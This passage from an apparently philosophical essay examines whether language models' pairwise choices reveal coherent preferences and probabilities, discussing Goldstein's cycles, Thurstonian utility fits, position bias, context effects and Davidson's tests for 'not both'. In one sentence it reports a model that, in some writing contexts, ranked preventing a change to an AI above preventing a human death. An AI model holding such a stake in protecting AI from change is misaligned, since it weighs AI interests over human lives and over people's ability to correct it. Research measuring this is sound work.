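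A ranking can pass all four tests without expressing what the model wants. Suppose a model ranks sentences about the trial by how probable each makes a rise in the company's share price. If the probability of a rise is 0.9 given success and 0.2 given either delay or failure, it is about 0.52 given "it is delayed or it succeeds", which is between the two. The value for T is 0.375, between those for B and not-B. Any quantity that averages over the ways a sentence could be true will behave like this, including how much the *user* would welcome the news. The tests can rule out probability and utterance likelihood as the basis of the ranking, but they cannot show whose preferences it expresses, or whether it expresses anyone's.

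### Goldstein's argument that choices must form cycles

The table leaves out transitivity because sorting by any number produces a transitive order. But a model that chooses between sentences two at a time may not be sorting by a single number. Each comparison is a new prompt with its own likelihoods for the possible answers, so the model could choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that a next-word predictor's choices must reflect what it is likely to say. An agent picks the action with the greatest expected value. A next-word predictor picks the description of an action that is most likely to follow the question. Goldstein thinks the two procedures differ in structure, so no amount of computing power will turn one into the other.

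In his example, a user asks a model to choose between two of three actions, X, Y and Z, with a separate conversation for each pair. The model's likelihoods for its answers reflect uncertainty among four preference orderings.

| Ordering | Probability | X over Y? | Y over Z? | Z over X? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.4 | yes | yes | no |
| Y, Z, X | 0.2 | no | yes | yes |
| Z, X, Y | 0.2 | yes | no | yes |
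| Z, Y, X | 0.2 | no | no | yes |

The probabilities of the orderings marked "yes" add up to 0.6 in every column. A model that always gives the most likely answer will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. If it will also pay a little for each exchange, a trader can repeat this cycle of trades and collect money at every step, which philosophers call a money pump. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle even when each voter's preferences are consistent.

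Someone with the same uncertainty who chose by expected value would avoid the cycle. If an action is worth 2 when it comes first in an ordering, 1 when it comes second and 0 when it comes last, then X, Y and Z each have an expected value of 1, so she would pay nothing to exchange one for another. Goldstein illustrates the structural difference with "or". When two sentences can't both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, while its expected value is a weighted average of their expected values.

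He makes two assumptions about the model. Its likelihoods must be semantically coherent, meaning that they derive from probabilities for what the strings express, and do so consistently across questions. The model must also be uncertain about which action it would choose. He expects both mainly because they help a model predict text accurately, since people mostly talk consistently but disagree with one another. He accepts that a model could avoid the cycles by violating either assumption.

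Even with both assumptions, Goldstein's conclusion is too strong. He writes that a cycle must appear once a model spreads its probability over enough orderings. Suppose a model gives probability 0.3 to X, Y, Z; 0.3 to Y, X, Z; 0.2 to Y, Z, X; and 0.2 to Z, Y, X. It spreads its probability more widely than the model in the table, yet it chooses Y over X, X over Z and Y over Z, which is a consistent order. The example in the table proves that a next-word predictor *can* have cyclic preferences, but whether it does depends on how the orderings it has learned overlap.

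Goldstein adds that chat programs usually choose their answers at random, in proportion to the likelihoods, and that such a program's rankings may form a cycle if it gives any probability to two different orderings. The same is true of anyone whose choices vary a little from day to day. An experimenter can repeat each question and see which answer comes up most often, as the lenient threshold requires.

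### Whether the argument reaches chat models

In a note, Goldstein calls fine-tuning irrelevant to his argument. A fine-tuned model does still produce text from the likelihoods it calculates for words. But his reasons for the two assumptions concern training for accurate prediction, and reinforcement learning has a different aim. Under the formula for rewards, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their rewards. If the reference model picks Z over X 60 per cent of the time, as in the table, and the answer "X" earns a reward greater by 1, then with β at 0.5 the trained model will pick X about 83 per cent of the time. This removes the cycle if the other two choices stay as they were. A larger difference in reward would make the answer close to certain, which is one of the escapes that Goldstein thought the training of language models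 would block.

Training could equally create a cycle. "X or Y?" and "X or Z?" are different prompts, so the reward for answering "X" to one doesn't constrain the reward for answering "X" to the other. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that a Bradley-Terry reward model cannot represent cyclic preferences, but this limit applies to replies to the same prompt. Developers could still reward "X" over "Y", "Y" over "Z" and "Z" over "X" as answers to three separate questions.

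Experiments support part of Goldstein's picture. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven models repeated choices on subjects from city populations to moral dilemmas. A single ordering with random noise could not account for the answers, and a mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted them better. One model's choices formed a cycle, in which it would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But the number of orderings varied greatly. For Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, one ordering was enough to predict its answers to the moral dilemmas, while its judgments of jokes required about three. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, a study of twenty models, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), including Goldstein, found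 that cycles became rarer as models became more capable. This is hard to reconcile with Goldstein's earlier view that cycles limit in principle what scale can achieve.

Goldstein describes a way to avoid cycles in a model's rankings. If the user asks all the questions in one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and keep to them. The order may then be consistent only because the model is sticking to whatever it happened to answer first. Separate conversations keep the answers independent, but Goldstein's cycles arise in them.

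### Answers that report a preference

When a diner says "the soup, please", someone who could predict her speech would find those words likely *because* she prefers soup. Similarly, when a chat model answers "the first" to a question about two sentences, the likelihood of that answer is quite different from the likelihood of either sentence. A model might almost never produce "it succeeds or it does not succeed" and still reliably choose it over "it fails".

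The likelihoods of answers could carry exact information about values. Goldstein mentions Boltzmann choice, a theory on which the odds of picking one option over another grow exponentially with the difference in their values, but leaves it for others to explore. If a Boltzmann chooser picks X over Y 60 per cent of the time, and Y over Z 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 3 to 2 for each pair. These odds multiply, so she must pick X over Z with odds of 9 to 4, or about 69 per cent of the time. The model in Goldstein's table picks X over Z only 40 per cent of the time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes another check, in which the experimenter adds a third option that is clearly worse than the other two. The odds between the original two should stay the same.

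By the formula for rewards, training might produce a Boltzmann chooser, but only if the reference model favoured neither answer and the reward for naming an option depended only on that option. Goldstein also concedes that a network might contain something like beliefs and desires that influence its likelihoods. He replies that its choices would still be incoherent, but this reply depends on the cycles being unavoidable.

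A more serious problem is that Davidson chose his data to avoid any assumption about what the speaker's words mean, but an experimenter who asks a model "Which would you rather have true?" already assumes something about what the words in the question mean to the model. The answer shows which sentence the model would rather have true only if the model understands the question as the experimenter does. Otherwise, the model might name the sentence it thinks more probable, the one that reads better, or the one that a helpful assistant ought to favour. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about grammar. A model that had never met the word "grammatical" could have learned the structure of a language and still be unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical.

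The experimenter can weaken this assumption by judging each question by the ranking it produces. Suppose that the rankings produced by "Which would you rather have true?" pass the tests for preference, while those produced by "Which is more likely?" pass the tests for probability. He then has evidence of how the model interprets the two questions that doesn't depend on their meaning in English. If he has tried many wordings, he should test the successful one again on new sentences, since it may have passed by luck. Some circularity remains, because the tests use "or" and "not", and an interpreter who started from nothing would have to identify those words first.

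### Acts in place of answers

An interpreter might watch which sentences a model chooses to make true instead of asking what it prefers. Wang and colleagues came close to this by having models choose one of two tasks and then carry it out, or at least begin it. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. For a given length of output, they tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. A model that picks the shorter list and sorts it makes a sentence such as "I sort ten words" true.

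This makes the choice more than a statement, but the models still had to understand the experimenters' verbal descriptions of the tasks. An experimenter could instead let a model learn by trial what two unlabelled commands do, but a model that works only with text would receive the results as more sentences. Even when a model fully understands a choice, what it chooses may differ from what it would prefer to be true, as in Broome's case of the twins.

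Acts also cover too few sentences. A model can sort a list but cannot make a drug trial succeed. No act can affect whether a tautology is true, so T, which the calculation of probabilities depends on, cannot be among the options.

Sentences with "or" cause a further difficulty. Suppose a model can choose to make "I write a poem or I sort a list" true. It can do either task and will presumably do the one it prefers, so the option is worth as much to it as that task. An interpreter who treated the option's value as the usual probability-weighted average of the two tasks' values would conclude that the model gave no probability to the task it liked less. The interpreter could let a random device pick the task, but then the model would have to understand that the device decides what it will do, and the interpreter would again be relying on bets, as Ramsey did.

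## Collecting a ranking by asking the model to choose

A model can make few sentences true by its own acts, so an interpreter has to collect most of its ranking by asking questions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Utility Engineering*. No procedure in current use comes closer to Davidson's. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. In each prompt, they presented the two options as observations about the world, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and required the answer A or B.

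The question suits Jeffrey's theory because it presents each option as a piece of news. The answers may still not express what the model would rather have true, depending on how it interprets the question.

### From choices to numbers

For each pair, Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 answers, ten in each order, and pooled them into a single proportion. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next in a bell curve, with a mean μ and a variance σ². On each occasion the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

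P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a distance along the standard bell curve into a probability. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the observed proportions.

Suppose outcomes A, B and C have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1 for every pair. The formula predicts that the model will choose A over B and B over C 69 per cent of the time each, and A over C 84 per cent of the time. If the model instead chose A over C only 55 per cent of the time, no means and variances could reproduce all three proportions. The variances allow for outcomes that the model judges less consistently. Raising only C's variance, to 3.5, lowers the predicted choice of A over C from 84 to 69 per cent, and of B over C from 69 to 60 per cent.

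The fit was good for capable models. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fitted means correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of the majority choices in pairs that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fit, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The researchers also drew outcomes three at a time and looked for cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of these triples formed a cycle, whereas tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25 per cent.

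The list of outcomes made consistency easier. It runs from an asteroid devastating the Earth to the gift of $10, so three outcomes drawn at random will often be far apart in value, and a model is unlikely to get their order wrong. Davidson's interpreter has to compare sentences that are much closer in value, such as "A or B" and "C or B" in the drug trial.

### The implicit lotteries

One of the experiments comes close to testing the desirability axiom. Mazeika and colleagues first used explicit lotteries, such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0", and checked whether the utility of each lottery matched the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. They then tried implicit lotteries, which are uncertain events, such as "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", whose probabilities the prompt does not give. The utility of that event roughly equaled the probability-weighted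 average of the utilities for individual candidates. Across models, the gap between a lottery's utility and the weighted average shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.68 for implicit lotteries and −0.87 for explicit ones.

Only one candidate can win, so "a Democrat wins" is true exactly when the first Democratic candidate wins, or the second wins, and so on. Writing Dᵢ for "candidate i wins", the desirability axiom requires

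des(a Democrat wins) = Σ P(Dᵢ)·des(Dᵢ) / Σ P(Dᵢ).

The desirability of "a Democrat wins" should be the average of the desirabilities of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by the probability that the candidate wins if a Democrat does. If three candidates have desirabilities of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.6 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.82. An explicit lottery tests something more like Ramsey's theory, since the prompt describes a bet and states the odds. An implicit lottery, like Jeffrey's "or" sentences, uses the probabilities the model already assigns to each possibility.

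The experiment still only approximates the axiom. "A Democrat wins" contains no "or", so the researchers had to know who might run, and leaving out a likely candidate would make the average inaccurate. Thurstonian means might also put every sentence in the same order as Jeffrey's desirabilities but space them differently, because the means depend on how often a model chooses one outcome over another, whereas desirabilities depend on where "or" sentences fall between their parts. The explicit lotteries give some evidence that the spacing is about right, at least in stronger models.

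A bigger gap is that the original 2025 version, including its appendices, doesn't explain where Mazeika and colleagues got the probabilities for their average. They write that the model has to infer these, but they might have asked the model, used their own estimates, or chosen the probabilities that fitted best. If they chose them to fit, the test was very weak, because some set of probabilities will match any value between the best candidate's utility and the worst's. If they used their own estimates, a mismatch might show only that the model disagreed with them about the election. Asking the model would avoid both problems, but Davidson's interpreter cannot do this, since he does not yet understand the speaker's answers.

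Even with sound probabilities, a model might pass the test too easily. If it ranked politicians only by party, all the Democrats would have about the same utility, and any weights would give nearly the same average. A harder test would use a sentence that could be true in very good and very bad ways, such as "the trial ends this year".

An interpreter could also run the test without outside probabilities by calculating them from the ranking, as Davidson intended. Suppose candidates X, Y and Z have desirabilities of 1, 0.4 and 0. If "X or Y wins" has a desirability of 0.8, X's share of the weight is (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or two thirds, so the model treats X as twice as probable as Y. If "Y or Z wins" has a desirability of 0.3, Y's share is three quarters, so the model treats Y as three times as probable as Z. X must then be six times as probable as Z, and "X or Z wins" should have a desirability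 of 6/7, about 0.86. The interpreter can check this prediction by asking the model to make choices that he did not use in the calculation.

Another experiment by Mazeika and colleagues suggests that models' rankings take account of what an outcome is likely to lead to. They designed 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states that could lead, with different probabilities, to two end states. In more capable models, the utility of a starting state was closer to what the utilities of its likely end states would predict. The fit was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion.

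### Ties and the order of the options

A forced choice doesn't let the model answer "equally good", but the test for equal probability depends on finding ties. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model may reveal a tie by picking the same letter when the options are swapped. When they offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it answered A whichever option came first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. Pooling the two orders turns "always A" into 50 per cent for each option, which the Thurstonian model represents as a tie. Across a wide range of models, this pooling made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* supports this reading, since it finds that position matters mainly when two options are close in utility.

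A model that pays no attention to the options would produce the same 50 per cent. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, compare such a model to a student who marks the first answer to every question without reading it. They put 18 dilemmas to nine models, 20 times in each order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the same letter in both orders for all 18, so its pooled choices looked almost perfectly balanced. When they used a different connection that let it reason first, this happened in only 22 per cent of the dilemmas and many of its choices became decisive, which showed that its apparent neutrality had come from the way they had asked.

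To tell whether a model is indifferent or just always picks the same letter, the interpreter can improve one option, as the researchers did with GPT-4o. An indifferent model should switch to the improved option, while one that always picks the same letter will not. The interpreter should also find out how much improvement it takes to make the model switch. If GPT-4o still answered A in both orders at $4,000, then $3,000 and $4,000 would both tie with the car, though the model presumably prefers the larger sum. Such ties violate Bolker's ordering condition and would make the results of the test for equal probability misleading.

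The interpreter could instead allow other kinds of answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them reply that the two were equal or that it depended. These replies made up between 48 and 100 per cent of each model's answers. An "equal" gives the interpreter a tie to check, but a "depends" gives him very little, because the model has not averaged over the ways a sentence could be true and may not have such an average.

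### How many answers, and about which pairs

Twenty answers give only a rough proportion. If a model is equally likely to choose either option, the proportion in 20 answers will be off by at least ten percentage points about half the time. An experimenter with access to the model's internal calculations can read the likelihoods of "A" and "B" directly. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does this for 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, and simplifies the Thurstonian model by giving every item the same variance. Reading likelihoods works best when the model answers at once. If it reasons in writing first, the likelihood of "A" depends on that reasoning, so the experimenter has to sample many rounds of it. Making the model always give its most likely answer is worse than either approach, because a 51 per cent preference then looks the same as a 99 per cent one.

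A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, so asking about each pair 20 times would require almost 2.5 million answers. Mazeika and colleagues used about 9,000 pairs. They began with a random selection, fitted the utilities, and then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had similar mean utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a replication that adds a behavioural test, also selects pairs as it goes. With a shorter list, an experimenter can ask about every pair. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, ten times each.

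Selecting which pairs to ask about is an efficient way to find an overall order, but Davidson's tests concern particular pairs, and the interpreter should ask about those directly. If he compares fitted means instead, the model's preferences will seem transitive even across pairs he never asked about, because numerical order is always transitive.

### The sentences that outcome lists lack

The sample outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues publish include no negations, no tautologies and no sentences joined by "or". Many of the outcomes could also be true together, since the same person could receive both a kayak and a horse. To calculate probabilities, an experimenter needs a set of sentences of which exactly one must be true, and all combinations of those sentences.

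Three such sentences produce seven items, as in the drug trial. That makes 21 pairs, or 420 answers at 20 per pair. Four sentences produce 15 items and 105 pairs, but ten produce 1,023 items and more than half a million pairs. Many small sets are therefore more practical than a single large one. The experimenter can include T in every set to give them a common zero.

The Thurstonian fit doesn't determine a zero, because adding 5 to every mean would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) sets the zero at an outcome called "no change", but this is not a substitute for a tautology, because it can be good or bad news. A woman who expects a pay rise would be disappointed to learn that her pay will not change, whereas she already knows that it either will or will not change.

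Compound sentences in English can be misread. "You receive a kayak or a horse" may sound like an offer to choose, which would be worth as much as the better of the two. "Poverty rates do not decline by 10%" is true if they decline by 20%, but a reader may take it to mean that poverty persists. The experimenter can reduce these problems by choosing events that nobody in the sentence controls and by trying several equivalent wordings, which should all rank equally. Tautologies about different subjects should also rank equally. If "it rains tomorrow or it does not" ranked well above "the trial succeeds or it does not", there would be no single T to use in the calculations. Davidson's first step, identifying the logical words, also requires sentences of the form "not both s and t".

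### Random variation and dependence on wording

Pooling many answers makes sense if they vary randomly around a settled preference. To see whether wording mattered, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the option labels, rephrased the question and placed it after long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across these changes. But they did not ask the models to make the choice as part of a different writing task.

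Trhlik and colleagues had five models choose among 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, yet on average 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Most of the movement was among similar outcomes. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranked preventing a change to an AI above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. In a separate experiment, Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, compared countries. Changing the context significantly altered its choices in 37 per cent of the tests, while paraphrasing did so in 10 per cent and changing the randomness of its answers in 5 per cent.

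In their finer details, these rankings therefore fail one of the tests for preference, because the order changes with the user's request. This could have a large effect on probabilities. Trhlik and colleagues found that the ratio between two outcomes' utilities, measured from "no change", was typically about 2.5 times as large in one context as in another. Jeffrey's formula calculates the odds of a sentence from a ratio of this kind, that of its negation's desirability to its own. If that ratio became 2.5 times as large, a probability of 0.5 would rise to 0.71.

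Models can also answer general questions differently from particular cases. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and then had them choose in scenarios that raised the same issues. They call the first answers stated preferences and the second revealed preferences, though in both cases the model is only answering questions. The share of answers favouring a given principle differed between the two by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu, Wang and Han left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on 84 per cent of the general questions.

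Some of these differences are not inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that one may sacrifice one life to save five, and it would have a car swerve into one person to spare five, but not into two people. Someone could reasonably think two deaths are too many. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which tests the model's beliefs about people in general. The follow-up scenarios are better evidence of inconsistency, because the model chose the more attractive partner when answering as "Peter" and the richer one when answering as "Kate", with the same looks and income.

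The gap between stated and revealed rankings also depends on which answers the experimenter counts. When Mahajan and colleagues let models answer "equal" or "depends" to the general questions and dropped those replies, the correlation between the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When they allowed the same replies in the scenarios, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few firm choices remained.

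Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran a more exact test in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of someone's tastes and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Others asked how far the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. Suppose the person would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for a second, and both cost $250. The second would have to become $100 cheaper to be as good an offer as the first.

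The researchers asked each of 300 questions 15 times and looked for the single set of values that came closest to all the average answers. The questions fell into nine groups. For five of the six models, no set of values fitted any group to within random error. The sixth, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, failed this test in four groups. The error left after fitting was between 2 and 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and between 19 and 45 per cent for hotels. In 2 to 13 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers. The models were estimating dollar values on someone else's behalf, so these results do not show that a model's own forced choices would fail in the same way.

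Ford and colleagues show how to separate two kinds of disagreement. They treat each answer as the sum of three things: the value that the best single set predicts, a fixed discrepancy specific to the question, and random error. Repeating the question averages out the random error but does not reduce the discrepancy.

When Chawla and colleagues repeated their analysis of forced choices separately for each wording and order, transitivity still failed significantly for every model and subject, so wording does not explain all of the remaining inconsistency. Their strict standard requires that a language model that usually chooses A over B and B over C choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. A Thurstonian model that gives each outcome its own variance can break this rule, so some of the failures may be compatible with the method of Mazeika and colleagues.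 A cycle, in which the language model usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, is not compatible, because a Thurstonian model always predicts that the outcome with the higher mean will be chosen more than half the time.

Pooling answers across wordings can completely hide a disagreement between them. Suppose a model chooses x over y 95 per cent of the time under one wording and 15 per cent under another. The pooled figure is 55 per cent, the same as for a model that is nearly indifferent under both, so the Thurstonian fit will treat the two models alike. Probabilities calculated from a pooled ranking may also be misleading. If s has a desirability of 6 and not-s of −2 under the first wording, the probability of s is 0.25. If the figures are 2 and −6 under the second, it is 0.75. Averaging the desirabilities gives 4 and −4, and therefore a probability of 0.5, which is wrong for both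 wordings. An experimenter should therefore fit each wording separately and pool the answers only if the results agree.

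## Finding "not", "and" and "or" from preferences alone

Jeffrey's formula gives the probability of a sentence from three desirabilities: its own, that of its negation and that of a tautology. An interpreter who has only a ranking of numbered sentences cannot use it, because he does not know whether sentence 31 is the negation of sentence 14, or whether any sentence on the list is a tautology. The test for equal probability also requires him to recognise "or". So he has to identify the speaker's logical words before he can calculate probabilities, though he can leave the rest of each sentence uninterpreted for now.

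Davidson planned to find one truth-functional connective and define the others from it. A connective is truth-functional if the truth of the whole sentence depends only on the truth of its parts. Only "neither-nor" and "not both" can each define all the rest. Joining a sentence to itself with either one gives its negation, since "neither s nor s" and "not both s and s" each amount to "not s". Given "not both" and "not", the interpreter can define "s and t" as the negation of "not both s and t", and "s or t" as "not both not-s and not-t".

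### Two attempts that failed

In his 1978 lecture, Davidson looked for a connective meaning "neither-nor". He proposed that an unknown connective ◦ has this meaning if the speaker prefers a sentence s to a sentence t exactly when she prefers t ◦ t to s ◦ s. The idea was that anyone who would rather have s true than t would also rather have not-t ("neither t nor t") true than not-s.

Rabinowicz explains that this principle does not hold in general and that Davidson needed to restrict it to probabilistically independent sentences, where the truth of one would not change the probability of the other. Davidson thought a test of independence could be based on preferences, but he did not provide one, and a later result by Isaac Levi suggests that no such test exists.

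Davidson's principle can fail even when s and t are independent. Suppose a woman has a 1 per cent chance of winning a raffle prize worth 100 to her, and a 90 per cent chance that her bus will be on time, which is worth 20. Neither event affects the other. Measured from T, winning the raffle has a desirability of 99 and losing it −1, while a punctual bus has a desirability of 2 and a late one −18. She prefers winning the raffle to a punctual bus, so by Davidson's principle she should prefer a late bus to losing the raffle. But she would much rather lose the raffle, because she expected to lose it. The principle does hold when s and t are equally probable, but the interpreter cannot find out which sentences are equally probable until he has identified the connectives. Even with suitable pairs, the test could not distinguish "neither-nor" from "not both", because s ◦ s means "not s" in either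 case.

Davidson next tried exclusive disjunction, "either s or t, but not both", in an unpublished 1979 lecture in Oslo. It cannot define all the other connectives, but it somewhat resembles one of Ramsey's bets, since "A if it snows, B if not" is a little like "either it snows and A, or it does not snow and B". Davidson's test for it was that s ◦ t should always rank between s and t, or level with one of them.

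Stig Kanger showed Davidson that exclusive disjunction can fail this test. In an example of Rabinowicz's, exactly one of C, D and E is true, each has a probability of one third, and they are worth 0, 2 and 3. Zero here is the value of C, not of a tautology. Let A be "C or D" and B be "C or E". Then A is worth (0 + 2)/2 = 1 and B is worth (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. A and B are both true exactly when C is true, so "A or B, but not both" amounts to "D or E". It is worth (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5, more than either A or B. Rabinowicz suspects that Davidson was thinking of incompatible sentences, for which his test agrees with Jeffrey's averaging condition.

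Kanger published a more general result in a two-page note in 1980. Suppose that, for any two sentences, "one or the other, but not both" must rank between them or level with one of them. If A ranks above B, this applies to X, the sentence "A or B, but not both", so X can't rank below B. B is equivalent to "A or X, but not both", so if X ranks below A, B can't rank below X either, and the two must be level. X is therefore always level with either A or B. X is also equivalent to "not-A or not-B, but not both", so by the same reasoning it is level with either not-A or not-B. Hence at least two of A, B, not-A and not-B must be level. In Rabinowicz's example they are worth 1, 1.5, 3 and 2, so no two are level.

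### The condition for "not both"

Davidson's last attempt, which Kanger helped to refine, was to look for "not both", the Sheffer stroke. It relies on the rule that a sentence and its negation cannot both rank above T or both below it. If ◦ means "not both", then s ◦ s is the negation of s, and q ◦ (q ◦ q) says that q and not-q are not both true, which is a tautology whatever q means. The interpreter can therefore check the rule without understanding any of the sentences. In Rabinowicz's slightly simplified version, ◦ means "not both" if and only if, for all sentences s and q:

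- if s ranks above q ◦ (q ◦ q), then s ◦ s ranks level with q ◦ (q ◦ q) or below it;
- if s ranks below q ◦ (q ◦ q), then s ◦ s ranks level with q ◦ (q ◦ q) or above it;
- for at least one pair of sentences s and t, s ◦ s and t ◦ t do not rank level.

The first clause requires that the negation of good news not be good news, and the second that the negation of bad news not be bad news. The third rules out connectives that satisfy the first two trivially. For example, "if-then" always satisfies the first two because "if s then s" and "if q then (if q then q)" are tautologies and so always rank equally. But it fails the third, because "if s then s" ranks equally with "if t then t" for every s and t. Davidson concluded that only the Sheffer stroke could meet the whole condition.

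### Connectives that slip through

Rabinowicz found that "neither-nor" also meets the condition. If ◦ means "neither-nor", then q ◦ (q ◦ q) says that neither q nor not-q is true, which is a contradiction. Contradictions have no place in Jeffrey's ranking, so no sentence ranks above or below q ◦ (q ◦ q), and the first two clauses are satisfied automatically. A connective that made every compound sentence false would pass for the same reason. To exclude both, Rabinowicz adds a clause requiring at least one sentence to rank level with or above some sentence of the form q ◦ (q ◦ q), so that the supposed tautology has a place in the ranking.

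With this addition, "not both" is the only truth-functional connective that passes. But ◦ might not be truth-functional, and Rabinowicz points out that "it is impossible that both" and "it is improbable that both" also pass. If success would be good news, then it is neither good news to hear that success is improbable nor good news to hear that there will be no success.

The interpreter could rule out these readings if he also knew which sentences the speaker holds true and which she holds false. Someone who thinks rain and wind will probably both come, but isn't sure of either, holds "it is improbable that both come" false. She does not hold "not both come" false, because she would then have to hold that both will come. Davidson chose to do without this evidence, which makes the interpreter's task harder here.

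Rabinowicz also objects that the method is circular. The test assumes that the speaker's preferences follow Jeffrey's theory. To check this, the interpreter must see whether "s or t" ranks between s and t when the two are incompatible, but he can't do that without already knowing which word means "or".

A speaker with a different kind of preference could mislead the interpreter. Suppose she ranks every sentence by the worst way in which it could be true. T leaves every possibility open, including the worst, so nothing ranks below it. For any s, the worst possibility makes either s or not-s true, so at least one of them ranks level with T. The words for "not both" therefore pass the test, and the interpreter identifies them correctly. But when he uses Jeffrey's formula, he assigns a probability of 0 to every sentence she would welcome, because its negation ranks level with T.

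Rabinowicz replies on Davidson's behalf that the interpreter can test the hypothesis. If he takes ◦ to mean "not both" and the whole ranking then satisfies Jeffrey's conditions, he has evidence both for his reading of ◦ and for the kind of preference he assumed. If it doesn't, he can try another connective, and eventually another set of data. This test would detect the speaker who thinks of the worst case, because that speaker would always rank "s or t" level with the worse of the two sentences, never strictly between them. It would also help distinguish "not both" from "it is improbable that both", because applying "not" twice gives a sentence equivalent to the original, but "it is improbable that success is improbable" is different news from "it succeeds".

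The reply is convincing if the ranking is complete and consistent. Davidson did not consider what an interpreter should do with a finite, noisy ranking, which several hypotheses might fit about equally well.

### Running the test on a model

An experimenter could begin with a list of English phrases and treat each as a candidate for ◦.

| Phrase | s joined to itself | q joined to (q joined to itself) | Expected result |
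|---|---|---|---|
| "not both … and …" | not-s | a tautology | passes |
| "neither … nor …" | not-s | a contradiction | depends on where the model ranks contradictions |
| "if … then …" | a tautology | a tautology | fails because s ◦ s and t ◦ t are always level |
| "both … and …" | s | q | fails whenever s and q are clearly apart |
| "it is improbable that both … and …" | "s is improbable" | close to a tautology | may pass |

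He also needs sentences that the model ranks clearly above or below T, because a sentence ranked equal to T cannot violate the first two clauses. With 40 sentences and five choices of q, he would compare each s and each s ◦ s with five supposed tautologies, making 400 comparisons per phrase. Asking each question 20 times, with the options in varying order, would produce 8,000 answers. A compound that repeats a sentence reads oddly, so he might write, "At least one of these statements is false: the trial succeeds; the trial succeeds."

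To allow for noise, the experimenter could count a violation only when s and s ◦ s each beat the tautology T in at least 90 per cent of answers, or each lose to it in at least 90 per cent. Models can be this consistent. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 50 clinical dilemmas, ten times each, and the median model made the same recommendation at least nine times in 82 per cent of cases. If a model placed s and s ◦ s above or below T independently and with equal chances, about half of the clear results would be violations. With "both-and", every clear result should be a violation, so this case shows whether the experiment can detect failures. With "not both", the violation rate should be barely higher than the rate of inconsistency when the experimenter asks identical questions twice.

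If the test fails, the pattern of violations may show why. A model that responds to a sentence's topic but ignores negation would rank both "a war begins" and its negation below T. If the supposed tautologies about war ranked far below those about the weather, the result for any s would depend on the choice of q.

Rabinowicz's added clause no longer excludes "neither-nor" when a model has to answer A or B, because the model will then place contradictions somewhere in the ranking. If it ranked them close to neutral, "neither-nor" could pass every test. The interpreter would then take "and" for "or", and would discover his mistake only when he checked the averages. In the drug trial, "it is delayed or it succeeds" has a desirability of 1.64 and "it fails or it succeeds" has 0.86. The interpreter would think these sentences were incompatible and mistake their conjunction for their disjunction.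 But both are true only if the trial succeeds, so the conjunction has a desirability of 6, which cannot be an average of 1.64 and 0.86.

### Testing words the interpreter already understands

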